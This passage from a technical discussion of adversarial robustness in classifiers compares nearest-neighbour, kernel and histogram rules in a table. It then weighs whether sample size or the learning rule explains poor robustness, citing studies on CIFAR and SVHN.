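
| Rule | Reaches the best accuracy on all distributions | Reaches the best astuteness on separated data | Reaches the best astuteness on all distributions after pruning | Neighbourhood-consistent |
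|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest neighbour | no | yes | yes | no |
| $k$ nearest neighbours, $k$ proportional to $\log n$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $k$ nearest neighbours, $k$ growing faster than $\log n$, $k/n\to0$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth shrinking more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kernel $1/(1+u^2)$ on a line, suitable bandwidth | yes | no | no | no |
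| Histogram | yes | no | no | no |

For a rule outside the table, a user can plot astuteness against sample size. A curve that is still rising suggests that more data will help. A curve that levels off below the ceiling, as the histogram's did on the noiseless half-moons, suggests that the rule converges to the wrong classifier.

A flat curve can also result from too little data. On CIFAR-100, Prach and Lampert's curve is almost flat at small sample sizes and rises only later. In their cube construction with 23 features, astuteness would stay near 50% up to 60,000 examples for every rule, even those with the right limit. A better test uses synthetic data with a known ceiling and only two or three features, so that a sample can be large enough to fill the occupied regions. A rule that fails there has a defect that more data won't fix. Passing is weaker evidence, since the rule may still need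 an impractical number of examples on the real data.

### Training algorithms or sample size

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri concluded in 2020 that, at least for non-parametric methods, training algorithms are mostly responsible for adversarial examples, because some consistent rules fail on separated data while others succeed. This shows that the histogram fails because of its learning rule. But their theorems assume that the sample grows without limit, so they cannot show whether a shortage of data is also a cause.

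Their conclusion is convincing when there are few features. With two features, a few thousand examples can cover the space densely, and the result then depends on the choice of learning rule. With many features, a rule that converges to the robust Bayes-optimal classifier can still do badly. Even on the breast-tumour data, which has only three features, nearest neighbours trained on pruned data did worse under attack than neural networks, which have no guarantee of convergence to that classifier.

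For neural networks on images, Prach and Lampert identify the amount of data as the main factor in robust performance. Their doubling experiment supports this for the networks they trained, but it does not show that a different learning rule would need as much data. Yang and colleagues added no data but used dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, this raised one network's accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%. On CIFAR-10, their most robust network gained about 4 points, roughly the gain Prach and Lampert got from doubling the data, although the attacks and measurements differ.

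Sample size and learning rule overlap as explanations, because a rule that uses its data better needs less of it. On images, adding data has the clearest measured effect of any remedy so far. Human vision suggests that a much better rule is possible, but people have also seen far more than 50,000 small images by the time they are tested.
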